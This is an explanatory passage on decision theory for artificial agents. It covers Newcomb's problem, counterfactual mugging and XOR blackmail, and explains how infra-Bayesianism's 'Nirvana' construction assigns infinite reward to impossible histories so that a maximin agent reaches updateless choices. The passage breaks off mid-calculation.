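# Assigning utility to impossible histories to encode counterfactual constraints in agents

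## Newcomb's problem and the histories an agent cannot produce

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends both on the choice and on facts the agent does not control. Some designs for artificial agents assign a utility, often an extreme one, to courses of events that cannot happen. The agent never receives this utility, but it changes how the agent ranks the things that can happen, chiefly in problems where something in the world has already predicted the agent's choice. Much of this work comes from theoretical research on AI safety, particularly infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built for agents whose world is too complex for them to model exactly. Kosoy explained the framework and the decision problems it is meant to handle in an interview on the podcast AXRP.

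### Histories, policies and environments

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from reward. At each time step, the agent performs an *action* from a finite set A and then receives an *observation* from a finite set O. A *history* is a finite or infinite sequence of alternating actions and observations. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* and some other texts use the word only for finite sequences and call the infinite ones destinies. A *policy*, written π, gives the agent's next action after every finite history, including those that will never occur. Policies can involve chance, but unless otherwise specified, "policy" here means a deterministic one, which gives exactly one action after each history.

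An *environment*, written μ, supplies the other half of the interaction. It takes a finite history and the agent's next action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. If H is the set of finite histories and ΔO the set of probability distributions over observations, an environment is a function

H × A → ΔO.

Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every finite history:

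P(a₁o₁ … aₙoₙ) = μ(o₁ | a₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · μ(oₙ | a₁o₁ … aₙ) if π prescribes every action a₁ … aₙ, and 0 otherwise.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each history, and a policy's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the histories' probabilities.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this picture dualistic. The agent is separate from the environment and influences it only through its actions, which are also the only information the environment has about the agent. This is accurate for a program that plays chess, but not when something in the environment can predict what the agent will do.

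### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, which Nozick (1969) brought into print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice, put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

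| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would cause. The agent's choice cannot change whether the money is already in the box. If the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any q, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

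*Evidential decision theory* treats the act as evidence about the rest of the world and weights each outcome by its probability given the act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. By this weighting, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so an evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind. The same reasoning looks worse in other cases, such as Everitt and colleagues' example of a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of infection, so the evidential agent refuses to pet it, even though petting doesn't cause infection.

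*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) originated in Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, before any observation, and then follows it, rather than choosing the act that looks best given what it now knows. In Newcomb's problem, it one-boxes, because agents with that policy find the million.

An updateless agent differs from an evidential one in counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy describes on AXRP. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100) and a policy of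 refusing has an expected value of zero, so the updateless agent pays.

Philosophers have not settled which advice is right. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of philosophers favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing. When critics object that causal theory's agents end up poor, its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Most of the designs that assign utilities to impossible histories are meant to lead an agent with an ordinary model of the world to the updateless answer.

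### A predictor does not fit in an ordinary environment

A simple environment can stand in for Newcomb's problem itself, because the agent learns what the opaque box held only after choosing. An environment that pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing reproduces every history that can occur with a perfect predictor. In effect, it wrongly fills the box after the choice, but no observation would reveal this.

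Counterfactual mugging cannot be modeled by an environment of type H × A → ΔO, whose only inputs are the history so far and the latest action. When the coin lands tails, the environment must return either the million or nothing, depending on whether the agent would have paid on heads. That is determined by the agent's policy at a history that has not occurred, which the environment does not receive as input.

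In a *policy-dependent* environment, the agent's observations and rewards can depend on what it would do after histories it may never see. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function that takes a whole policy and the observations so far and returns a distribution over the next observation. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes a similar approach and gives an example without Newcomb's boxes. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on a copy of the history in which every reward is zero. The real agent receives a reward of +1 if the simulated agent acts the same way, and −1 otherwise, so it is rewarded for ignoring past rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions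 a related everyday case, in which human drivers anticipate the driving style of an autonomous car.

With the extra input, a theorist outside the problem can solve it by computing the expected utility of each policy and choosing the policy with the highest. The input is less useful to an agent that has to learn about its world from the inside. Such an agent normally tests hypotheses about which observations follow which actions, and Kosoy points out that "it will predict what I do" is not a hypothesis of that form. To state it in full, the agent would also need a model of itself. A complete self-model is usually too big to fit among the agent's own hypotheses, and an agent that heard a forecast of its own action might do the opposite.

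### Three treatments of an impossible history

To choose, an agent has to consider what would follow from actions it will not take. This is harmless in the dualistic picture, because μ returns a distribution for every action, whether or not the policy ever prescribes it. It becomes a problem when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose a deterministic agent knows its own program, and therefore knows that it will one-box. A history in which it takes both boxes contradicts its policy and so has probability zero, which makes the probability of any result given two-boxing 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that face agents embedded in their environments, uses this division by zero to show how self-knowledge interferes with ordinary decision-making.

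A perfect predictor rules out further histories, whatever the agent's policy. No agent receives $1,001,000, and no agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. The causal argument for two-boxing relies on both of these outcomes. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 with $0 if it is empty, so each comparison includes an amount from a history that no agent can produce.

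Keeping the agent slightly unsure of its own actions avoids the division by zero, but can give it bad estimates of what an unlikely action would lead to. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not deliberate about it, and they accept that the model then differs from the deterministic policy the agent follows. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong with the example of an agent confident that it always takes the left path, except in the unlikely event that a cosmic ray damages its circuits. For this agent, "if I went right" means "if my circuits were damaged", which is a poor guide to where the right-hand path leads.

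A designer can delete impossible histories from the calculation. Without the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes, Newcomb's problem becomes a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports this view but calls it an oversimplification, because the one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both boxes. That objection relies on the $1,001,000 outcome, so it will not persuade someone who has deleted it.

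Deletion has a worse problem, unrelated to causation. Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging thinks the two predictions equally likely, independently of the coin, and deletes any history in which its action on heads contradicts the prediction. Three equally likely histories remain for each policy. The payoffs for paying are −$100, $1,000,000 and $0, which average $333,300. The payoffs for refusing are $1,000,000, $0 and $0, which average about $333,333. Refusing therefore looks $33 better, although against a perfect predictor refusers get nothing and payers average $499,950. The error comes from the history in which Omega wrongly expects payment, the coin lands tails and the refuser collects $1,000,000. This history isn't deleted because the agent is never asked to pay on tails, so no action contradicts the prediction.

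Another approach is to **define counterfactuals** over impossible histories, which requires a theory of what would happen if the agent did what it provably does not do. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, name such "logical counterfactuals" and the selection of whole policies as promising directions for research. Existing theories of "if" offer little help. On Robert Stalnaker's account, a conditional is true when its consequent holds in the nearest world where its antecedent holds, and it is automatically true when there is no such world. For an agent that cannot take both boxes, "If I took both boxes I would be rich" and "If I took both boxes I would be ruined" are therefore both true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning, and leave the problem open.

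The last option is to **assign a value** to the impossible history and keep it in the calculation. The designer chooses this utility for its effect on the agent's decision, and does not need a theory of what would really have happened. The main example is the Nirvana construction of infra-Bayesianism, which gives an enormous reward if a prediction about the agent proves wrong. Some proof-based agents do something related by taking any action they can prove they will not take. The right utility depends on how the agent combines the possibilities it considers. An infinite reward with any positive probability outweighs everything else in an average, but an agent that considers only the worst case can ignore it.

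### Knightian uncertainty and the worst case

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probability. A convenient way to represent it is with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For an event that either happens or does not, the set might include every probability from 0.3 to 0.45, with the agent having no view about which is correct. Infra-Bayesianism starts from sets that are closed and convex, meaning that they include their limits and every mixture of their members.

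Such a set can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits. The set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is zero expresses a hypothesis about the even bits and places no constraint on the odd ones. A single distribution cannot do this, because it has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too.

With no weights on the members of the set, the agent cannot average over them, and it needs another rule. *Maximin* ranks each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set and chooses the policy that ranks highest. For a set C of environments, this is

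the policy π that maximises min over μ in C of E[U | μ, π].

The "min" in the formula, which picks the least favourable member, is customarily called *Murphy*, after Murphy's law. The name does not imply that the agent believes in an enemy.

Aryal and colleagues give an example with a two-armed slot machine. Each pull pays 1 or 0. The chance of a win lies between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and an unknown mechanism resets both chances before every pull. Murphy sets each arm to the bottom of its range, so the maximin agent always pulls the second arm and can count on an average of at least 0.4. An agent with a single prior might choose either arm, depending on the prior. If it spreads its belief evenly over both ranges, it compares averages of 0.5 and 0.6 and also pulls the second. If the first arm's range extended up to 1, however, that arm's average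 would rise to 0.65 and this agent would switch to it. The maximin agent would still pull the second arm, because the bottom of the first arm's range would still be 0.3.

Murphy picks an environment after the policy is settled, so what the agent faces can depend on its policy even though every environment in the set is an ordinary one. This is close to what a predictor does, but maximin alone still fails on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the set contains an environment in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. Murphy picks the empty box whatever the agent's policy, so two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. The maximin agent therefore takes both boxes, because of a $0 payoff in a history where a perfect predictor expected two-boxing and the agent one-boxed.

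## Rewarding the agent when a prediction about it is wrong

In 2020 Kosoy and Appel (who publishes as Diffractor) proposed a way to stop the maximin agent from guarding against the impossible $0 payoff in Newcomb's problem, without giving it a model of the predictor. They kept the impossible history in the agent's beliefs but gave it an infinite reward, which they called *Nirvana*. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it ignores the history with infinite reward and chooses as if the prediction will be right.

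### From one policy-dependent environment to many ordinary ones

The construction starts from a policy-dependent environment, written here as a function ν with the policy as an extra input:

Π × H × A → ΔO,

where Π is the set of deterministic policies. Kosoy and Appel get rid of the extra input by filling it in. For each policy π′ in Π, they write π′ permanently into the policy slot, which leaves an ordinary environment of type H × A → ΔO. The same move turns a function of two variables, f(x, y), into a family of functions of x alone, one for each value of y.

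Each of these environments reacts as if the agent followed π′, whatever the agent really does. In Newcomb's problem, hard-coding "two-box" produces an environment with an empty opaque box, and nothing so far prevents the agent from one-boxing in it and getting $0. The next step therefore adds a special observation, N, which stands for Nirvana. It ends the history and counts as infinite reward. After a finite history h and an action a, the finished environment μ_π′ behaves as follows:

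- If a = π′(h), it draws the next observation from ν(π′, h, a).
- If a ≠ π′(h), the next observation is N.

The agent then applies maximin to the set of all the environments μ_π′, one for each deterministic policy.

The agent reaches Nirvana when its action differs from the hard-coded policy, which is not always the same as the predictor making a mistake. Suppose Omega is right only 99% of the time. If one-boxing is hard-coded, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, and a one-boxer who finds it empty gets nothing. Only taking both boxes would lead to Nirvana in that environment.

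The agent can hold this set of hypotheses without being able to predict itself. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the agent has Knightian uncertainty about Omega's prediction, so the set allows Omega to predict anything. The agent's later action shows whether the prediction was right. Both the prediction and this check fit the usual format of actions followed by observations. The infinite reward is fictitious, but the agent will never discover this, because a perfect predictor never makes the wrong prediction that would trigger the reward.

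### Newcomb's problem with and without Nirvana

Newcomb's problem has only two deterministic policies, so the set contains two environments and their mixtures. The opaque box is full in the environment that hard-codes one-boxing and empty in the one that hard-codes two-boxing.

| Agent's policy | One-boxing hard-coded | Two-boxing hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
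| Two-box, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box, with Nirvana | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the agent compares a worst case of $0 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, so it takes both boxes. Nirvana assigns infinite reward to the two outcomes that are impossible with a perfect predictor. Murphy, who picks the lower payoff, now gives the agent $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

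Replacing the $0 with infinity changes a maximin agent's decision, because the $0 was the reason one-boxing looked bad. Replacing the $1,001,000 has no effect, because it was never a two-boxer's worst case. Murphy cannot make one-boxing look bad again by mixing the environments. If a mixture gives the two-boxing environment any probability ε above zero, a one-boxer's expected utility is (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 + ε × ∞, which is infinite.

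Within each environment, the agent's choice still has no effect on what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist could accept either environment as a description of the world. The choice and the contents are linked only because Murphy picks the environment after the agent chooses.

The same method applies when the predictor is unreliable. With 99% accuracy and no Nirvana, Murphy picks the environment with two-boxing hard-coded, whichever policy the agent follows. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. With Nirvana, the worst case is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures that an evidential agent would compare.

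Here is the general argument for why Murphy matches the hard-coded policy to the real one. Let V(π) be the expected utility of π when the policy slot of ν also contains π. If Murphy picks μ_π, the agent never contradicts the hard-coded policy and gets V(π). Suppose instead that Murphy picks μ_π′ for some other policy π′. If the agent has any chance of reaching a history where π and π′ prescribe different actions, it has a chance of reaching Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite. Otherwise, the agent behaves exactly like a follower of π′ and gets V(π′).

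If every wrong guess about the policy has some chance of being exposed, the worst case for each policy π is V(π). Maximin then selects the policy with the highest V, which is the updateless choice. This condition fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where a false prediction can keep the agent out of the only situation that would refute it. An infinite reward makes even a tiny chance of exposure enough to deter Murphy, which a finite reward does not always do.

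### Murphy must always have a way to avoid Nirvana

If every environment in the set led some policy to Nirvana, that policy's worst case would be infinite and the agent would choose it over everything else. Kosoy and Appel rule this out by requiring that, for every policy, a hypothesis's set contain at least one possibility in which Nirvana has probability zero.

The construction above meets the condition because μ_π never sends a follower of π to Nirvana. A small change to the set of environments can violate the condition. Suppose a designer is confident that the agent will one-box and so keeps only the environment where that prediction is hard-coded. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 there, but two-boxing leads to Nirvana, and Murphy has no other environment to pick. The agent therefore takes both boxes, expecting infinite reward. If the predictor is perfect, the agent gets $1,000.

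One faulty hypothesis can also override all the others. An infra-Bayesian agent normally has a prior over many hypotheses, each of them a set. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages these worst cases using the prior. If a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a billion gives some policy infinite worst-case utility, the average for that policy is infinite too, and the agent would follow it regardless of what the rest of the prior implied.

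Kosoy and Appel add a condition for cases in which Nirvana is delayed. A possibility might contain no Nirvana for the first thousand steps and then offer a chance of it whatever the agent does. Someone who inspected only those thousand steps would consider it safe for Murphy. The condition prevents this mistake by treating Nirvana as if it had already happened once it becomes unavoidable.

The construction uses only deterministic policies, also to avoid an infinite worst case. Otherwise, an agent could toss a private coin, one-boxing on heads and two-boxing on tails. Whichever action was hard-coded, the agent would contradict it half the time. Both environments would then have infinite expected utility, so tossing the coin would look better than any deterministic policy.

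Kosoy and Appel put the randomness in the environment instead. The agent deterministically decides to consult a random number generator, then responds to the number it observes. A hard-coded policy can match this behaviour exactly. They also consider this approach more realistic, because a real generator may be biased or missing, and someone else may be able to read its output. An agent that assumes a private source of perfect randomness cannot represent these problems.

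### Comparison with evidential decision theory

With Nirvana, the Newcomb table has finite entries only where the hard-coded policy matches the real one. An evidential agent that gives zero credence to wrong predictions considers the same two outcomes, so the construction might seem to be evidential decision theory with a more complicated way of ruling out wrong predictions.

This is correct for Newcomb's problem, where both agents compare $1,000,000 with $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also observe that evidential decision theory agrees here with choosing the best policy in advance. They suggest that even a causal agent might one-box if it thinks it could be the predictor's simulation, because one-boxing would then cause the predictor to fill the real box. In a simple version of this argument, the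 simulated agent wants the real one to have the money, and a probability of just over 0.1% of being the simulation is enough.

One-boxing is weak evidence of how an agent reasons. Aryal and colleagues write that their infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", whereas an evidential agent misrepresents the causal structure. Both agents one-box, so the Newcomb experiment cannot distinguish them by their behaviour, though other problems can.

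One of them is counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads, and pays it $1,000,000 on tails if it would have paid on heads. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem with the sides of the coin reversed and a prize of $10,000, which makes a policy of paying worth $4,950 before the toss. The table gives expected utilities before the toss for the $1,000,000 version.

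| Agent's policy | Paying hard-coded | Refusing hard-coded | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, without Nirvana | $499,950 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Refuse, without Nirvana | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, with Nirvana | $499,950 | ∞ | $499,950 |
| Refuse, with Nirvana | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

Without Nirvana, paying has a lower worst-case payoff than refusing, because Murphy can have Omega take the $100 on heads and withhold the prize on tails. With Nirvana, the agent compares an expected $499,950 for paying with $0 for refusing, so it pays.

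An evidential agent refuses once the coin has landed heads, because it then assigns probability zero to tails. This holds even if the agent is certain that Omega predicts correctly, because the prediction affects only the payment on tails. The two agents differ in whether they still give weight to the outcome that did not happen.

Nirvana also avoids the problem with deleting individual histories, which left refusers a chance of collecting the million. In the table, that payoff occurs in the environment where paying is hard-coded, which also sends a refuser to Nirvana on heads. Murphy must choose or reject each environment as a whole, so the infinite reward on heads also rules out the undeserved million on tails.

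XOR blackmail separates the theories in another way. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a version in which a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, considers sending a letter stating that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this is true.

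Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, and refusing is evidence that it has them. The evidential agent therefore pays, preferring a loss of $1,000 to a loss of $1,000,000. However, paying does not affect whether the house has termites. An owner who always pays receives the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time, and has an expected loss of $10,990. An owner who always refuses receives it only when there are termites and has an expected loss of $10,000.

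Under the Nirvana construction, the agent refuses to pay. If it refuses in the environment that hard-codes paying, it has a 99% chance of getting the letter and contradicting the prediction. If it pays in the environment that hard-codes refusing, that chance is only 1%, but this is still enough to make its expected utility infinite. Murphy therefore chooses the environment that matches the agent's policy in both cases, and refusing is the cheaper policy. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* reaches the same decisions in all three problems with a later version of the construction, which replaces Nirvana with a state that represents a contradiction.

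| | Causal | Evidential | Maximin with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The last column contains the policy with the highest expected utility before anything happens, which is the standard UDT uses. Someone who rejects that standard will not find the table persuasive. In presenting counterfactual mugging, Nesov left open whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning. One reader objected that the coin has already landed and the game won't be repeated, so paying cannot improve the chance of a prize. Another replied that, before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being such a person means paying when asked. The Nirvana construction lets an agent act on the second view but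 does not show that this view is correct.

### After the coin lands

The calculation for counterfactual mugging evaluates whole policies before the toss, but an agent that learns also has to update its beliefs when it sees heads. An obvious way to do this is to condition each environment on heads separately and then apply maximin. Paying then yields −$100 if paying is hard-coded and infinity if refusing is. Refusing yields infinity if paying is hard-coded and $0 if refusing is. The worst case is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent no longer pays, even with Nirvana in place.

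Kosoy says on AXRP that counterfactual mugging is "exactly the perfect example" of this failure, in which an agent abandons a policy it previously considered best. The remedy is to keep some information about the branches that the observation has ruled out. Each member of the set becomes a probability distribution with two numbers attached:

- a scale λ, which records how probable that member made what the agent has observed
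- an offset b, which records the expected utility from branches that did not happen

Under one member of the set, a policy's value is λ times its expected utility from here on, plus b. Sets of these scaled and shifted distributions are more general *infradistributions* than the closed convex sets of ordinary distributions described earlier. As Aryal and colleagues present the update rule, an observation restricts each distribution to the branch that occurred and adds the expected utility of the other branches to b. A final step rescales everything, which doesn't affect which policy ranks highest.

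In counterfactual mugging, both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so λ is 0.5 for each. With paying hard-coded, tails would have brought $1,000,000 half the time, so b is $500,000. With refusing hard-coded, b is zero. The agent now evaluates its options after seeing heads:

- **Pay:** $500,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $499,950 if paying is hard-coded, and infinity if refusing is.
- **Refuse:** infinity if paying is hard-coded, and $0 if refusing is.

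These are the same values as before the toss, and the agent pays. Kosoy and Appel prove the general version of this result, called *dynamic consistency*. If the agent prefers one way of continuing to another after updating, it would have had the same preference at the start, holding fixed what it does in the other branches.

Bayesian updating needs only the probabilities and the observation, but this rule also needs the agent's utility function and its policy for situations that did not arise, since both affect b. If Nirvana could have occurred in a branch that the observation has ruled out, b would be infinite and every remaining option would look equally good in that environment. Kosoy and Appel therefore discard such possibilities before updating.

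### The Maximin UDT theorem

The examples suggest that infra-Bayesian agents make the same choices as updateless ones. Kosoy and Appel state this as a theorem, which they call "Maximin UDT". The theorem uses a *belief function* Θ, which assigns to each policy a set of possible distributions over histories, with scales and offsets where needed.

Take a set S of policy-dependent environments. For each policy π and each environment e in S, put π into the policy slot of e, let π interact with it and record the resulting distribution over histories. The distributions recorded for π form a first draft of Θ(π). Some technical steps turn the draft into a proper hypothesis, including adding mixtures and limits and rescaling the values. The theorem says that, if S satisfies a continuity condition, this always works and leaves the best policies unchanged:

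argmax over π of [inf over e in S of E(U | e, π)] = argmax over π of E_Θ(π)(U).

The left side contains the policies with the best worst case when every environment in S responds to the agent's real policy. The right side contains the policies the infra-Bayesian agent ranks highest. If S contains a single environment, there is nothing to minimise over, so the left side is the updateless choice.

With one environment, the theorem holds because the theorist puts the real policy into the policy slot when building Θ, and the later steps only rescale and shift the values of all policies together, which cannot change their ranking. Θ contains no Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel use separate results to translate belief functions into sets of ordinary environments with Nirvana added. The translation works directly for Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, but needs an extension when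 a false prediction can go unrefuted.

The continuity condition limits the influence of the distant future. For any tolerance ε, there must be a time n such that any two policies that agree up to n produce nearly the same behaviour now, with probabilities differing by at most ε. The same n has to work for every environment in S. In Newcomb's problem repeated forever, Omega may fill the box on the condition that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds. It may not require the agent to one-box in every future round, because a single deviation in the distant future would then empty the box today. Kosoy and Appel need a condition of this kind to prove that a best policy exists. A finite set of environments meets the uniform version if each environment meets the condition individually.

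Kosoy claims on AXRP that UDT had no formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. For a single, fully known environment, UDT can be defined as choosing the π with the highest V(π). It is harder to give an agent hypotheses from which it could arrive at that choice by itself, and the theorem does not prove that it can. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that, in analysing the decision problems, they assume the agent already has the right hypothesis, and they regard learning it from repeated encounters as the more interesting question. They also assume that the agent knows its entire policy, including what it would do in branches that never occur, which they describe as an ideal that real agents do not meet.

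Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega depends on which predictor it expects to meet. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request for $100. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise play Nesov's original game with Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. The agent therefore pays if p is below about 33% and refuses if p is higher.

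If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about which predictor it will meet, S contains two environments. Paying is worth $4,950 with Omega and $0 with No-mega, while refusing is worth $0 with Omega and $10,000 with No-mega. Both policies have a worst case of $0, so maximin ranks them equally.

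## The sign and size of the payoff

Nirvana is a reward, even though it marks outcomes that a perfect predictor makes impossible and designers usually penalise what they want to exclude. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so rewarding wrong predictions makes Murphy avoid environments where they occur. A penalty would have the opposite effect.

### Reward or penalty, worst case or best case

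Best-case reasoning, the opposite of maximin, ranks each policy by its expected utility under the most favourable member of the set. Combining the two signs with the two rules gives four possible designs, and the policies in Newcomb's problem have the following values under each.

| Payoff for a wrong prediction | Rule | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Worst case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
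| −∞ | Best case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| −∞ | Worst case | −∞ | −∞ | No preference |
| +∞ | Best case | +∞ | +∞ | No preference |

The payoff enforces the constraint only if the decision rule discards it. A minimum discards very large values and a maximum discards very small ones, so the first two designs compare only the outcomes with correct predictions. The other two designs, which combine a penalty with the worst case or a reward with the best case, select the imaginary payoff for every policy, so all policies receive the same value.

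Some texts reverse the signs, which can make the first design look like the second. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* measures outcomes by loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its worst case is the maximum. It assigns a contradiction a loss of zero, the best possible score, so this is still a reward combined with worst-case reasoning.

The two working designs agree whenever a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed. They can differ if the agent would never reach a situation where it contradicts the hard-coded policy, because the payoff then has no effect. The worst-case agent assumes the most damaging prediction that would never be exposed as wrong, and the best-case agent assumes the most favorable one.

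Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who edited the Alignment Newsletter, raised the second design with Kosoy and Appel, calling it "anti-Nirvana". Shah asked whether a reward of minus infinity for a wrong prediction would produce the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem if the agent also reasoned from the best case. Kosoy said it would. Appel advised against it, arguing that the agent would expect a misprediction whatever it did and so have no reason to prefer any policy. Shah then clarified that the proposal included the switch to the best case. Kosoy's answer is correct for the second row of the table, and Appel's warning is correct for the third.

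A finite penalty does less damage than an infinite one, because an infra-Bayesian agent averages the worst cases of many hypotheses. If the Newcomb hypothesis gives both policies a worst case of −$5,000,000, it lowers their averages by the same amount and doesn't change which is higher. The agent ignores the hypothesis, as it would ignore one in which a meteor kills it whatever it does. An infinite penalty makes every policy's average minus infinity, so the agent loses its preferences about everything else too.

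### Kosoy's case for the worst case

Shah questioned whether worst-case reasoning is necessary, since a penalty with best-case reasoning also works. The obvious justification is caution about risk, but Shah pointed out that human risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning, and that none of the results seemed to depend on it.

Kosoy uses the worst case because it yields performance guarantees. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and Kosoy told AXRP host Filan (2021) that an agent whose real environment lies inside one of its sets will learn this and exploit it. The guarantee holds if the hypotheses are learnable, meaning that some policy, given enough patience, does almost as well on each of them as an agent that knew from the start which one was right. In the limit of patience, the infra-Bayesian agent then gets at least the highest value that a policy can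 guarantee across all the environments in any hypothesis that is true of its own environment. Kosoy says that best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee.

The two-armed slot machine from Aryal and colleagues shows how best-case and worst-case agents differ if the first arm's chance of winning can be anything from 30% to 100%. The best-case agent pulls the first arm because that arm might win every time, though it might win only 30% of the time. The worst-case agent pulls the second arm, which has at least a 40% chance of winning.

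One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work objected that worst cases are a strange basis for action, since in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds and dies. Kosoy replied that the agent takes the minimum only within each of its hypotheses. A hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. The agent assumes the worst only about features of the world that none of its hypotheses describe.

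Shah was still unsure what a set of distributions represents. If it describes reality, it seems to leave no room for a separate attitude to risk. Suppose another agent chooses some of the bits in a sequence, and a gambler suspects that this agent slightly favours 1. A cautious gambler might place a small bet on 1, whereas one with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would not bet at all. Kosoy answered that a plain set of distributions does describe reality, in the sense that the true distribution is assumed to belong to the set. If utility is linear in money, an agent using such a set should always stake either everything or nothing on a single bet.

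The scaled distributions that the agent needs for updating can make an intermediate choice best. In Kosoy's example, the agent has 50 cents and can bet at even odds on whether the outcome is 0 or 1. One distribution in its set gives 0 with certainty and has a scale of 3, and the other gives 1 with certainty and has a scale of 1. If the agent bets 25 cents on 1, it has 25 cents after a 0, which the scale triples to 75, and 75 cents after a 1. Any other bet lowers one of these two figures. Shah admitted to being confused about the philosophical implications and asked what fact about the world would determine such scales. Kosoy answered that the scales describe a guarantee whose strength varies with the true distribution.

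Shah also suspected that several decision rules would work with some version of the device, as long as the agent did not average over its Knightian uncertainty. *Minimax regret*, an alternative to maximin, supports this. An agent's regret in an environment is the best payoff available there minus the payoff it gets, and the rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In plain Newcomb's problem, an agent using this rule two-boxes, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both environments.

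Suppose that contradicting the hard-coded policy earns the agent a payoff N of more than $1,000,000. The largest regret is N − $1,000,000 for one-boxing and N − $1,000 for two-boxing, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret one-boxes. This works only if N is finite, because an infinite N makes both regrets infinite. Kosoy mentions minimax regret as a tempting rule, but says it reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function.

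### Why an agent that averages cannot use the device

An ordinary expected-utility agent has a probability for each prediction and weights the payoffs accordingly. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that it assigns a fixed probability of 0.9 to the predictor having expected one-boxing. As before, N replaces the money if the agent defies the prediction. Its expected utilities are:

- **One-boxing:** 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × N
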